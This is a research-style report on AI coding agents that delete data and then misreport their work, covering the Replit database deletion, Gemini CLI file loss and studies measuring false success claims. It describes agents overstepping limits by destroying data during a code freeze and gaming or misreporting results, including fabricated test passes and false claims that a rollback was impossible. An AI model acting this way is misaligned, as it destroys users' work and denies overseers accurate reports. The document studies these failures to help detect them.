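Screenshots of a confession show the agent's exact words to the user, so they are strong evidence of a misreport. But they don't show that the confession is true, and they leave out whatever the user didn't capture. For example, the Replit screenshots that Gizmodo describes show that the agent said it had panicked because the database looked empty, but they don't show that the database had looked empty.

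News stories rarely add evidence, and several that share one source can look like corroboration. The AI Incident Database's entry on Replit, *Incident 1152*, lists five reports, all of them news articles that appear to go back to Lemkin's posts and Masad's response. Retelling can also introduce errors. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin had reported a successful rollback the day after the deletion.

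A vendor can confirm what its own systems did, as Masad did for Replit, but it has a reputation to protect and little reason to discuss what its agent said. A full trace is the best evidence of what an agent said and which commands it ran, but people who studied the apparently complete transcript of Gupta's session could not work out where his files had gone.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) ranks a company's own post-mortem highest, followed by a vendor's confirmation, a security advisory, a researcher's disclosure, the victim's account and, last, news reports alone. This order is sensible for establishing what was damaged, but less so for establishing what an agent misreported. For example, Railway's post explains how its API deleted the PocketOS volume, but the agent's confession comes from Crane, the victim.

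| Case | Best public evidence | Evidence of what happened to the data | Evidence of what the agent said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Lemkin's posts and Masad's confirmation | Good for the deletion, poor for its extent | Screenshots of some messages |
| Gemini CLI | An apparently full transcript | Gupta's comment, quoted by someone else | Good |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev's own post-mortem | Good | A few quotations |
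| Supabase | A Reddit post and press reports | The developer's word | A few quotations |
| The mirror | Press reports of a deleted Reddit post | The developer's word | A few quotations |
| PocketOS | Posts by Crane and Railway | Good, since both sides agree | The confession |
| Baude | A screenshot and press reports | Baude's word | Part of the exchange |
| Antigravity | One anonymous forum post | The user's word | None quoted |

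### The Swedish television series

On October 14, 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Its unnamed sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. Örn (2026) summarized the story that morning for the news site Omni in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"). The broadcaster, TV4, had confirmed a "technical breakdown" but did not know of any AI involvement. That afternoon, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the agent's role as an open question.

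TV4 investigated and blamed human error. This finding was public by October 15, but some outlets still attributed the deletion to an AI agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports the finding under a headline that blames an agent. Prada's (2026) *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* mentions human error in the subtitle, but the article itself presents the agent's deletion as fact.

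TV4's explanation also has gaps. In *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, Priestley (2026) reports that the program director blamed a failed backup. That explains why nobody could restore the episodes, but not who deleted them. No server log is known to be public. Still, TV4 is probably right, because a named broadcaster that has investigated is a better source than anonymous insiders, and admitting human error makes it look bad. The raw footage survived, so TV4 can have the season edited again, but it won't air until 2027.

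A change manifest might have settled the question on the first day, though this is an inference. The manifest would have had to show who made the change, which its six fields don't cover. If an agent had been working through an editor's login, the server would have recorded the editor's name, so the manifest would need to identify the program as well as the account.

### Checking 253 incident records

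Wang and colleagues use the Swedish case to illustrate why incident reports need checking. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI models to collect reports of agent incidents, compare them with better sources and recreate some of the incidents as experiments. They collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. For each one, a model looked for the most detailed source it could open, such as a post-mortem or the victim's own account.

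The check confirmed 168 records as they stood and another 76 after a correction, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records, including the Swedish one, conflicted with their sources, and seven remained unconfirmed.

This is fairly good evidence that the incidents happened, but the details are less reliable, since three in ten records needed correcting. Some of those errors may have come from the researchers' own summaries and not from the press. A record would also count as "confirmed" if it accurately repeated a victim's misunderstanding of what happened.

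### Rebuilding the incidents

To test whether the reported cause could have produced the damage, ROGUE-AI goes through these steps:

1. A model turns the report into a small offline environment with a task, some tools and the hazard that the report blames.
2. It also builds a matched control, which keeps the task but removes the hazard.
3. A model from another vendor reviews the build. A deliberately reckless script then checks that the harm is possible with the hazard and doesn't occur without it.
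4. The models under test attempt the task several times in both versions.
5. Ordinary code inspects the final files, database rows and sent messages to decide whether harm occurred. The agent's own report doesn't count.

The effect of the hazard on a given model is

τ = Pr(harm with the hazard) − Pr(harm without the hazard)

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without it, a difference of just under 18 percentage points. The five models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and at most 1% of sessions without it.

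The researchers attempted 108 replications of 96 incidents, and 89% of the replications reproduced the harm. That figure is generous, because a replication counts if even one session is harmful. In the main runs, which gave each of five current models three attempts, only 57 of the 108 replications, about half, met that standard. The researchers reproduced another 39 by rerunning the remaining 51 with older or weaker models, in some cases also giving the agent more turns or adding product details that the original report had left out.

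The results also depend on how the builder fills the gaps in a report. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only six of its versions matched the first ones on whether the incident repeated.

A failed replication is weak evidence against a report. In one replication, which used `terraform destroy` with an old state file as in Grigorev's accident, the coding products Codex CLI and Claude Code did no damage in three sessions each. But Grigorev's accident followed a long evening of confusion about duplicates and archives, which a short test may not recreate. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the 12 failed replications to missing context of this kind.

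A successful replication can make a thinly documented story more believable. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in all 30 repeat sessions of a rebuilt scenario involving recursive deletion through links, the same kind of hazard as in the mirror case. The developer's original post is gone, but the accident it described clearly happens easily.

### What the Replit replication tested

In the Replit replication, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search for executives in a demo app during a code freeze. According to the project's README, the preview, test and production versions share a database. The test suite recreates the table of executives every time it runs, so an agent that runs the tests to check its repair wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database.

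The models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions, and the rows survived in all 15 control sessions. The rate varied widely between models. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped the rows, even in 60 repeat sessions. GPT-5.6-sol wiped them in none of its three sessions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash must therefore have wiped them nearly every time. When GPT-5.6-sol ran in Codex CLI and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, both asked for permission because of the freeze, and neither did any damage in three sessions.

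The experiment shows that sharing a database with the live app is dangerous, but it doesn't show how Lemkin's data disappeared. His agent reported running a push command, not a test suite. An agent might treat running tests as a routine step that a freeze allows, but pushing a change to the database is much harder to reconcile with a freeze. Replit's agent could have deleted the data either way.

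The replication also tests for the damage but not the misreport. Wang and colleagues measure what agents reported afterwards only across all the replications combined, where the final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash and in 18 of 49 with GPT-5.6-luna. They don't separate omissions from denials, although an agent that never noticed the damage could omit it without writing anything false. They also didn't test whether agents wrongly call a rollback impossible, which was the most consequential thing Replit's agent told Lemkin.

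### Warning the agent about the hazard

Wang and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage by changing what the agent read. Most of the changes added a note after every tool output. They tested each model on the 7 to 11 replications it had failed most often.

| Change | Sessions with harm, across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
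| The user's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| A note that states the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| A note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

In the Replit replication, the most effective note to the agent stated that the tests drop the production database. Repeating the rule helped much less, which fits Lemkin's experience of repeating instructions to his agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved the most, causing harm in 1 of 40 sessions when the note included this consequence.

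The result supports showing users what a command would destroy before it runs, but only by inference, since the researchers tested warnings given to agents, not lists shown to people. They had also built the hazard themselves and knew exactly what to warn about, whereas real software such as Replit's would have had to discover the problem first.

Asking the user for confirmation worked even better, and none of the five models caused any harm in 27 sessions each. But the user was a simulation that approved only the actions the task called for, and real people are less careful. GPT-5.6-luna also finished only 7 of its 27 tasks, though the other models did well.

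### Which cases become public

Lemkin is an investor with a large audience, Crane runs a company, and Baude is a law professor. People like this get attention when they complain. A striking confession also attracts attention, and the three deletions by Claude Code might have received far less coverage if the agent had mentioned them only in passing in a routine summary. So the published cases probably overrepresent dramatic deletions and frank confessions.

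Counts of incidents share this bias and also depend on how each source defines an incident. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, reviewed 7,246 public records for the security company Cyera and found 188 cases in which agents harmed an organization without any attacker. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, require a source and a supporting quotation for every entry. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, limits its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* to cases in which agents knowingly went against the user's wishes.

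| Catalog | Cases | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Halamish and Tokarev | 188 | Harm to organizations without an attacker, September 2023 to May 2026 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 92 | Safety failures without an attacker, 2022 to September 2026 |
| Wang and colleagues | 62 | Harm in real use without an attacker, January 2025 to October 2026 |
| METR | 44 | Deliberate action against the user's intentions |

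None of these numbers is a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. Kumar and colleagues make this point about their own registry and compare it to NASA's voluntary reporting system for aviation, which can't show how often incidents happen either.

Cyera's figure deserves the most caution. Cyera promotes the "188 alarming cases" on a site that also sells products called Agent Guardian and AI Runtime Protection. That commercial interest doesn't make the number wrong, but the report has other problems. Its three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or the 344 cases that Cyera calls verified. Cyera blames an AWS outage on Amazon's Kiro agent, although Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to coverage that Wang and colleagues cite. Cyera also wrote, a month after Crane had announced the recovery,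 that PocketOS had permanently lost some recent data.

Halamish and Tokarev concede that they probably missed many incidents that companies kept quiet. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) want researchers to search public sources more systematically for AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals. Such searches should find more cases, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote about.

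Misreports are especially likely to go unpublished, because a user who believes one won't know to report it. Replit's agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't restore his database, and the claim is known to be false only because he tried the rollback anyway. If he had believed the agent, he would probably have posted that his data was gone for good, and the incident databases would have listed the agent's statement as accurate.

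## How often do agents' reports misstate what was done?

Agents' reports are often wrong, at least in software work. In the best sample of ordinary reports so far, more than a third contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Most of these claims seem to be about whether something was finished or working. False accounts of destroyed data, like the one Lemkin received, appear to be a small share of them.

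Several studies from 2026 count false reports without starting from the famous cases. They use different samples and different definitions of a false report, so each percentage means little unless the reader knows both.

### A sample of ordinary reports

Yang and colleagues used SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to public logging. They picked 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They then removed reports that were out of scope or impossible to classify, which left 435.

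One researcher compared each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it was false or unsupported, but not merely because a test was lacking.

Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. The rate for individual claims was lower, at about one in five. The paper's figures work out to 484 unfaithful claims among the 2,356 that the researchers could judge. A long report can be mostly accurate and still count among the 162.

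Yang and colleagues warn that the 37.24% figure describes only their sample and doesn't estimate the share for the whole collection. They took one report per session, so a report from a long session was less likely to be selected than one from a short session. They also left some claims unresolved, so the true share in the sample could be higher. Developers who opt into public logging are early adopters, and it is unclear whether the figure would hold inside companies.

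The study covers much more than misreports of changed state, including wrong explanations of bugs. It relies on the trace because the researchers couldn't restore the original systems and inspect them, so a report that accurately repeated a false success message would probably have passed.

### What the claims got wrong

The breakdown by type comes from a separate set of 339 claims. In each case, a user challenged the claim and the agent then admitted the problem. A claim can have more than one label.

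| Problem | Claims | Share of the 339 |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated what the work achieved | 235 | 69.3% |
| Gave a wrong or unsupported technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% |
| Misreported the result of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| Misreported an action | 13 | 3.8% |
| Credited work to the wrong feature or service | 13 | 3.8% |
| Credited work to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
| Misreported a quantity | 11 | 3.2% |
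| Gave the wrong source for something | 3 | 0.9% |

The agents that overstated their success had often done real work. In 110 of the 235 claims, they left out part of the job. In others, their code failed under a condition they had said it would handle, or they treated a small test as proof that the whole thing worked.

In one case, an agent working on a live service credited work to the wrong version. It pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but its result listed an older commit. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

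In another case, a user asked an agent to update a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project). The agent merged the changes locally, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository, and the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository). The user noticed that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent tried another branch name, which didn't help, then found the mistake and pushed to the fork.

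A change manifest would probably have contradicted both reports, though this is an inference. In the production case, it would have listed the push but no change to the running service. In the pull request case, it would have named the main repository as the target.

Neither agent destroyed anything, and most problems of this kind were a nuisance. Resolving one took a median of three further user messages and less than six minutes of recorded agent time.

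The 3.8% share of misreported actions could be too low, because the set includes only claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a false statement about a command that ran an hour ago. However, the category also includes trivial errors. In the example that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent claimed to have added a tooltip to a button when it had only imported the code for one.

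### A detector that reads the trace

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to compare a report with the trace that came before it. It picks out claims that can be checked against the trace, looks for supporting or conflicting evidence, labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and explains why. The categories in the table above guide its search. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

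FaithDetector scored 93.06% on a measure called macro-F1, against 80.42% for the baseline. The measure is built from two simpler ones:

- **Precision:** of the claims that the detector flagged, the share that really were unfaithful.
- **Recall:** of the claims that really were unfaithful, the share that the detector flagged.

F1 combines them so that a detector can't score well by flagging everything or almost nothing:

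F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaithDetector identified unfaithful claims with 90.93% precision and 86.98% recall, for an F1 of 88.91%. Its F1 for faithful claims was 97.21%. Macro-F1 weights the two scores equally, so the much larger number of faithful claims doesn't dominate the result.

The difference is easier to see in counts, which can be worked back from the published percentages:

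| Method | Unfaithful claims caught, out of 484 | Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 |
| Baseline | 289 | 78 |

These results may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy, since the researchers acknowledge that their own labels could share its errors. One of its false alarms is also debatable. An agent said that an installation command had created a file, which that command normally does, and the researchers accepted the claim. FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked for the file, which is a reasonable objection by the standard of a read-after-write check.

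FaithDetector reads records but does not inspect the system. It could catch the claim "deployed and healthy" because the trace named the older commit. It might also have flagged the claim that Lemkin's data was unrecoverable as unsupported, but only a check of Replit's platform could have shown that it was false. It could not have found Gupta's files.

### Counting complaints

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a model to find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. A second pass discarded episodes without enough evidence, leaving 16,118.

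In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent misreported the status of its own work, usually by announcing success too early. One developer asked an agent to confirm that a job was completely finished. The agent said all 10 tasks were in place, and the developer replied with an error about a missing database column.

The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not sessions. It represents about 3,640 episodes, which would affect less than 18% of sessions even if each came from a different one. Yang and colleagues examined only one report per session and found problems in 37% of those reports. The two studies used different samples and standards, but the gap suggests that users don't complain about many unfaithful claims.

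Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The overall rate of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so misreporting may not have become more common.

Only 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 90.50% caused only wasted effort or lost trust. These figures cover every kind of complaint, not only false reports. The severity labels are the weakest part of the study, since the model matched the experts' labels only 64% of the time. When the researchers reran 500 sessions with another model, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, which is reassuring, but the rate could still be well above 0.07%.

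In one of the 11, an agent repeatedly changed the Terraform configuration of a service that stored user accounts, and the developer said this had destroyed user data. The agent admitted that its latest change would have deleted the accounts again. Tang and colleagues label the episode a violation of the developer's constraints, not inaccurate reporting.

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 Reddit posts from eight communities and used a model to identify 4,367 that described an agent mishandling a delegated task. These posts contained 6,623 separate failures. Agents misrepresented their actions in 679 of the failures (10.3%) and the state of their environment in 213 (3.2%). One user, for example, found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

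These two categories are fairly close to misreports of an action and of the resulting state, but the evidence comes from users' own accounts. The percentages also reflect what people choose to post about. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found practically no correlation between how often Reddit posts described a type of failure and how many participants had experienced it. Participants also rated the more severe types as harder to notice, so counts of complaints may miss some of the worst failures.

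Bug reports are skewed further toward serious harm. Al Hasan and Biswas found 547 safety incidents in 16,586 bug reports. An incident could have more than one of their three labels for false reporting (unsupported claims, forged evidence and false assurance), so between 86 and 189 incidents, or 16% to 35%, had at least one.

Their example of the unwanted configuration change is one of the clearest misreports of changed state in these studies. According to the developer's bug report, the agent repeatedly and falsely claimed to have reversed the change. It also said that Git's comparison with the saved version, which anyone could have run in seconds, showed no changes.

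Al Hasan and Biswas found data loss in 170 of their incidents, or 31%. Tang and colleagues found damage that was hard to reverse in 0.07% of theirs. The definitions differ, but much of the gap probably comes from where the complaints were made. Developers complain in chat about problems as small as a broken button, but file bug reports for serious ones such as losing weeks of work.

### Tests with a known answer

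Researchers can avoid relying on complaints by setting the tasks themselves. Smyth and colleagues asked 12 models to review collections of files, and in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one required file unread. This is a striking number, but it isn't the rate of false reports, because an agent can skip a file and admit it. The runs divided as follows:

- **Opened every file:** 366
- **Falsely claimed a complete review:** 409
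- **Left the gap unmentioned:** 213
- **Admitted the gap:** 152

Agents made an explicit false claim at the end of 35.9% of runs. The figure rises to 54.6% if it includes runs where the agent didn't mention that its review was incomplete, although silence is not strictly a misreport. Including these runs makes a large difference for some models. For example, Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in only 8 of its 100 runs, but didn't mention that the review was incomplete in another 54.

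The test measures what agents read, not what they changed. Smyth and colleagues also deliberately made it hard, using large collections of files partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, and they warn against applying their rates to all agent tasks. Within the test, agents that made the false claims missed 58.2% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened everything.

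Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, come closest to measuring how often agents misreport the state they changed. They asked coding agents to build or extend other agents, then ran the resulting agents on hidden test cases. In the tasks to extend an existing product, 33 of 50 attempts produced an agent to test. The researchers compared what each of these agents reported with logs of its effects, the final state and the output files, and found a contradiction in 13 of the 33.

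In one case, the agent reported that a change to a workspace had been applied exactly once. But the test environment had recorded no local change, and a file that should have arrived was still missing.

The 13 false accounts came from the agents that the coding agents had worked on, not from the coding agents themselves. An attempt counted if the delivered agent made a false claim in at least one of its six test cases, so the share of runs with a false claim could be anywhere from 7% to 39% of the 198 test runs across 33 deliveries.

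The coding agents' own final reports were more accurate. On the other two kinds of task, the records contradicted 9 of 61 reports, and in all nine the agent said it had finished. They contradicted none of the 21 reports in which an agent admitted partial completion or failure. Trusting every admission would still be risky, since Replit's agent and Gupta's both made false claims about recovery while confessing.

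Some delivered agents also made changes they should have refused, and at least one acknowledged the changes in its report. It had accepted 80 late updates after a job was canceled, altering records that should have stayed the same.

### Why the percentages can't be pooled

The main figures from the six studies are shares of different things, and the researchers checked them against different evidence:

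| Study | Figure | Share of what | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 37.24% | Sampled reports | The trace |
| Tang and colleagues | 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | The conversation |
| Mittal and colleagues | 10.3% and 3.2% | Failures described on Reddit | The user's post |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 16% to 35% | Confirmed safety incidents | The bug report |
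| Smyth and colleagues | 35.9% | Runs of five demanding review tasks | A record of what the agent read |
| Wang and colleagues (AgentSWE) | 39% | Delivered agents, each tested six times | Effect logs, final state and output files |

A developer's ordinary report, a deliberately tedious file review and six tests of a newly modified agent give an agent very different opportunities to be wrong, so an average of these numbers would be meaningless. Three of the numbers are close to 37% by coincidence.

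The studies aren't fully independent either. Yang and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both used sessions from SWE-chat, and the 339 disputed claims come from episodes that Tang and colleagues had already labeled as inaccurate reporting. So the two studies' agreement that agents announce success too early is weaker confirmation than it looks. The controlled tests offer better support because different researchers found the same behavior using different tasks.

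### False accounts of destructive changes

In the famous cases, as is typical, the agent claimed more than its evidence supported, but the stakes were unusually high. Misreported actions of every kind made up 3.8% of the disputed claims. Damage that was hard to reverse appeared in 11 of 16,118 episodes, regardless of how the agent reported it.

It is hard to tell from these figures how often agents make false claims about whether lost data can be recovered. Yang and colleagues sort unfaithful claims into 11 types and Mittal and colleagues sort failures into 23, but neither list has a category for such claims. One like the claim Lemkin heard would be counted under a broader category.

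Agents could misreport most of the destruction they cause even if false accounts of destruction are a small part of all false reports. As an invented example, suppose that agents complete 10,000 tasks and make a false claim in 3,700 of the reports. They destroy data in ten of the tasks and misreport it in six. Those six are less than 0.2% of the false reports but 60% of the destructive cases. Someone who has just lost a database needs to know the second percentage, and none of the six studies provides it.

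ROGUE-AI's replications come closest to measuring how often agents' reports misstate what was done, but they combined omissions with denials. The published incidents can't provide a rate either, because nobody knows how many deletions went unreported.

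## Did the agents have reason to know that their reports were wrong?

Gemini CLI's agent had little reason to doubt its first report, that it had moved Gupta's files into the new folder, but it had no good grounds for its second report, that the files were permanently lost. Replit's agent is harder to judge because its trace isn't public, which has allowed very different descriptions of what it was doing.

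### Lying, confabulation and faulty tools

Lemkin accused the agent of lying. According to Tom's Hardware, he nicknamed it "Replie" and said that even an apology email he had asked it to write contained lies or half-truths. He was less sure that it had lied about the rollback. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

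The technology site Ars Technica attributed the agent's false claim about rollback to confabulation, in which a model produces a plausible statement with no knowledge behind it. Its article, reposted as technology24foryou's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), also describes how Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave users several conflicting reasons for its own brief suspension. Another excerpt, Creative Collaboration's *Why it’s a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025), adds that a model may describe its own capabilities slightly differently each time it is asked the same question. If so, Lemkin might have received a different answer about rollback by asking again.

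Others blame the surrounding software for giving the model wrong or incomplete information. According to LatestLY, Masad said the agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. In the Hacker News discussion of Gupta's files, which frontpage reproduces, the user gpm described coding tools that cut a command's output short, left out a file the user had asked them to send, or didn't tell the model whether a command had failed.

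An agent can be both missing information and confabulating, as when it lacks the right documentation and confidently declares a rollback impossible. Lying is a more specific charge, because the agent must have had the correct information and reported something else. A trace can at least show whether that happened.

### A test on the trace

The test takes one false statement from a work report and looks at the messages, tool calls and results that came before it. Suppose that an agent reports "Backup saved" and no usable backup exists. The trace might contain any of the following (the example is invented):

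| What went wrong | What the trace contains |
|---|---|
| The tool result was false or missing | A success message for a backup command that never ran |
| The agent misread or ignored a true result | A folder listing with an empty backup file, then "Backup saved" |
| The agent never looked | A command that starts a backup in the background, and nothing that checks on it later |
| The report contradicts what the agent had correctly registered | The same listing, then a message that the backup is empty and needs redoing, then "Backup saved" with no second attempt |

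Only the last row provides even preliminary evidence of deception. The message in the middle shows that the agent had understood the correct result. Without that message, the agent's careless reading of the result would explain the false report equally well.

Yang and colleagues describe an agent that was investigating why an app played no sound. An assessment it had delegated suggested that one component might not be receiving audio, but the agent's final report stated as fact that the component's stream carried none. The agent misread the assessment, since the "might" was in the record. In another session, an agent reported a list with "infinite scroll", although the saved code used a "Load more" button. The report seems to contradict the code, but the wording may just have been loose.

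Even a clear contradiction between the report and an earlier result wouldn't prove intent. The software may have trimmed that result from a long conversation before the model wrote its report. Training can also produce false assurances. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated tool results learned to add assurances of success to them, which raised its scores from an AI judge without making the simulation more accurate.

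Hacker News user johnisgood argued that lying requires an intent to deceive, which language models lack. Another user, recursive, replied that models can have objectives that false statements serve, and that the difference between real and simulated intent isn't useful. Recursive has a point about the effect on users. A trace can show that an agent's report contradicts its context, but not what the model intended. Smyth and colleagues, for example, found that agents claimed to have done complete reviews when their own context contradicted this.

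### When the tool result is false

Cursor users have documented how a tool can mislead an agent. In early 2026, the Mac user who posted *Agent cannot run any CLI commands* found that every command returned no output, a running time of 0 milliseconds and exit status zero. This included `false`, a command designed always to fail.

The user had renamed the project folder, and the agent's terminal tool was still trying to work in the old one. Restarting the computer and reinstalling Cursor didn't help. The commands began to work after the user noticed the old folder's name in one of them and told the agent that the folder no longer existed. Cursor's staff agreed that the tool had returned "fake results" and should have shown an error.

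Staff confirmed a different cause on Windows in *[Windows] Agent terminal tool*. Cursor always ran the agent's commands through PowerShell, whatever the user's settings, but this user's organization blocked PowerShell. Windows killed each process as soon as it started, and the tool reported exit status zero with no output. The tool also reported success for a command to write a test file, but no file appeared.

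Users had reported similar faults in December 2025. In *Agent Terminal not working*, one user described builds that instantly returned success without starting. Cursor's staff called this kind of failure a known issue in slightly earlier Windows versions.

By mid-2026, some Cursor users on Windows were getting no exit status from shell commands. Staff explained in *[Windows] Agent Shell tool returns 'no exit status'* that Cursor's command sandbox didn't support Windows, so the connection closed without reporting a result. Newer versions hid the sandbox option but could leave it on for people who had used it before. In *Sandboxed shell commands return no exit status*, staff said a later version had fixed the problem.

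An agent that gets no status has reason for doubt, and several agents did tell their users that something was wrong. But *Agents unable to read terminal commands output*, a user's report, says that agents tend to ignore such errors silently or only remark that the terminal isn't working "for some reason". Staff confirmed that the output was missing in that case, but not the user's claim about how agents respond. When an agent gets no status and reports success anyway, both the agent and the tool are at fault.

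A false zero is harder to notice, especially with some of the commands that change the most. An empty result from `echo hello` is suspicious because the command should print a word. But on a Mac, commands that create a folder or delete a file normally print nothing when they work, so the only clue would be the implausible running time.

A user on Google's developer forum reported a similar problem in a product other than Cursor. According to *[BUG/Windows] grep_search returns false 0 results with absolute file paths (Workaround included)*, an agent's search tool wrongly found no matches when given a file's full path. The user said the agent then treated existing code as missing and sometimes destroyed it.

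These Cursor threads show that a tool can give an agent false evidence, and that the company behind the tool may confirm this only after a user has investigated at length. None of the threads includes a false work report about destroyed data, and nothing connects the faults to the PocketOS deletion, which also involved Cursor.

### Applying the test to Replit and Gemini CLI

The judgments in this table are inferences from the public record.

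| Statement | Best explanation so far | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: a rollback is impossible | The agent never looked at the right documentation | Whether it searched and got a wrong or empty result |
| Replit: all database versions are destroyed | The agent never checked | Whether any tool result suggested this |
| Replit: the false unit test results | None | Everything |
| Replit: the invented people | The report may have contradicted what the agent had registered | Whether the agent ever presented them as real |
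| Gemini CLI: the files are in the new folder | The agent never looked at the destination | Whether the tool withheld or distorted a result |
| Gemini CLI: the data is lost for good | The agent read too much into a failed search | Very little |

Masad's explanation and his remedy both support the first row. Analytics India Magazine lists mandatory access to internal documentation among Replit's fixes. That fix would make little sense if the agent had already read the right page and contradicted it. But Masad had an obvious interest in an innocent explanation, and Replit hasn't published the trace.

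The agent's report on the unit tests could fit any part of the test for whether it had reason to know the report was wrong. The agent might have reported passes without running the unit tests, or misread a failure. The unit tests might also have passed for a bad reason, such as running on fake data. Lemkin's charge would be much stronger if the trace showed that the agent had acknowledged a failed unit test and then reported a pass.

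Lemkin's best evidence may be the records of invented people. The agent wrote those records, so its trace must have shown it creating them. If it later told Lemkin that the people were real, and the earlier messages were still in its context, its report contradicted those messages. However, developers routinely fill unfinished apps with sample data, and no published message shows the agent calling these people real.

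The record for Gemini CLI is better, although the AI Incident Database describes the transcript as a purported record of the "full powershell conversation". The transcript shows what appeared in Gupta's terminal, which isn't necessarily everything the model received. In one Cursor case, for example, *Agent terminal runs commands but shows no output*, a partial fix let the agent see a command's output while the user's terminal stayed empty. So the transcript doesn't entirely rule out that the model received an altered result, or none at all.

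If stray backslashes did send Gupta's files to the C: drive, neither of the two explanations fully fits the first report. In that case, the tool's success messages were true, but they applied to a slightly different command from the one the agent had written.

The second report shows no sign of deception. The agent disclosed how weak its evidence was by telling Gupta that it couldn't search outside the project folder, and an agent trying to hide something would be unlikely to do that.

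### What a confession is worth

Many people think it is pointless to ask an agent why it did something. A Hacker News user called nullc suggested demonstrating this by writing a false history of the conversation, then asking the model why it did the things in it. Nullc said the model will invent reasons for actions it never took, such as wanting to see whether the user was paying attention.

Gpm defended asking the model because it reads a long history faster than a user can. Gpm conceded that the model also does a worse job, but said that a surprising answer can show the user where to look. Another user objected that the model being asked is the one that made the mistake. Gpm replied that finding an error in a record is a different task from avoiding it. That seems right, since people also catch mistakes on a second reading.

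The two sides mostly address different questions. A trace can show which command an agent ran, and the user can check whatever the agent points to, but the trace doesn't record a motive. Yang and colleagues used confessions in roughly this way when they checked agents' admissions against the records, which supported most of them. This suggests that an admission is a good reason to investigate. However, developers had already objected to all of the claims involved, so the result doesn't show how often agents confess to mistakes they didn't make.

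"I panicked" is an answer about motive. It would be evidence of what caused the Replit deletion only if the agent were more likely to write it after one cause than after another. Suppose that in cause A, the agent saw empty query results and rushed into a repair, while in cause B, it ran a routine database update without noticing that it would empty the tables. The weight of the statement depends on this ratio:

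Pr("I panicked" | A) / Pr("I panicked" | B)

The statement probably doesn't help to choose between the two explanations, because Lemkin's question invited the same apology either way. The part about empty queries is more useful, since the trace would show whether any query had come back empty.

Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin kept pressing the agent until it admitted to making things up. Goedecke argues that filling a conversation with admitted failures makes further mistakes more likely, because a model's earlier messages influence its later ones. He recommends correcting the error briefly, or going back to the point before it and starting again. He doesn't test this, but the same influence weakens the confessions as evidence. Once the agent had called itself deceptive, its later admissions were partly continuations of the first one,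 so Lemkin couldn't count each as separate confirmation.

The most useful clue in the Cursor case with the renamed folder was a command in which the agent tried to write to a path inside the old folder. The agent had never mentioned that folder before.

### Who has to fix what

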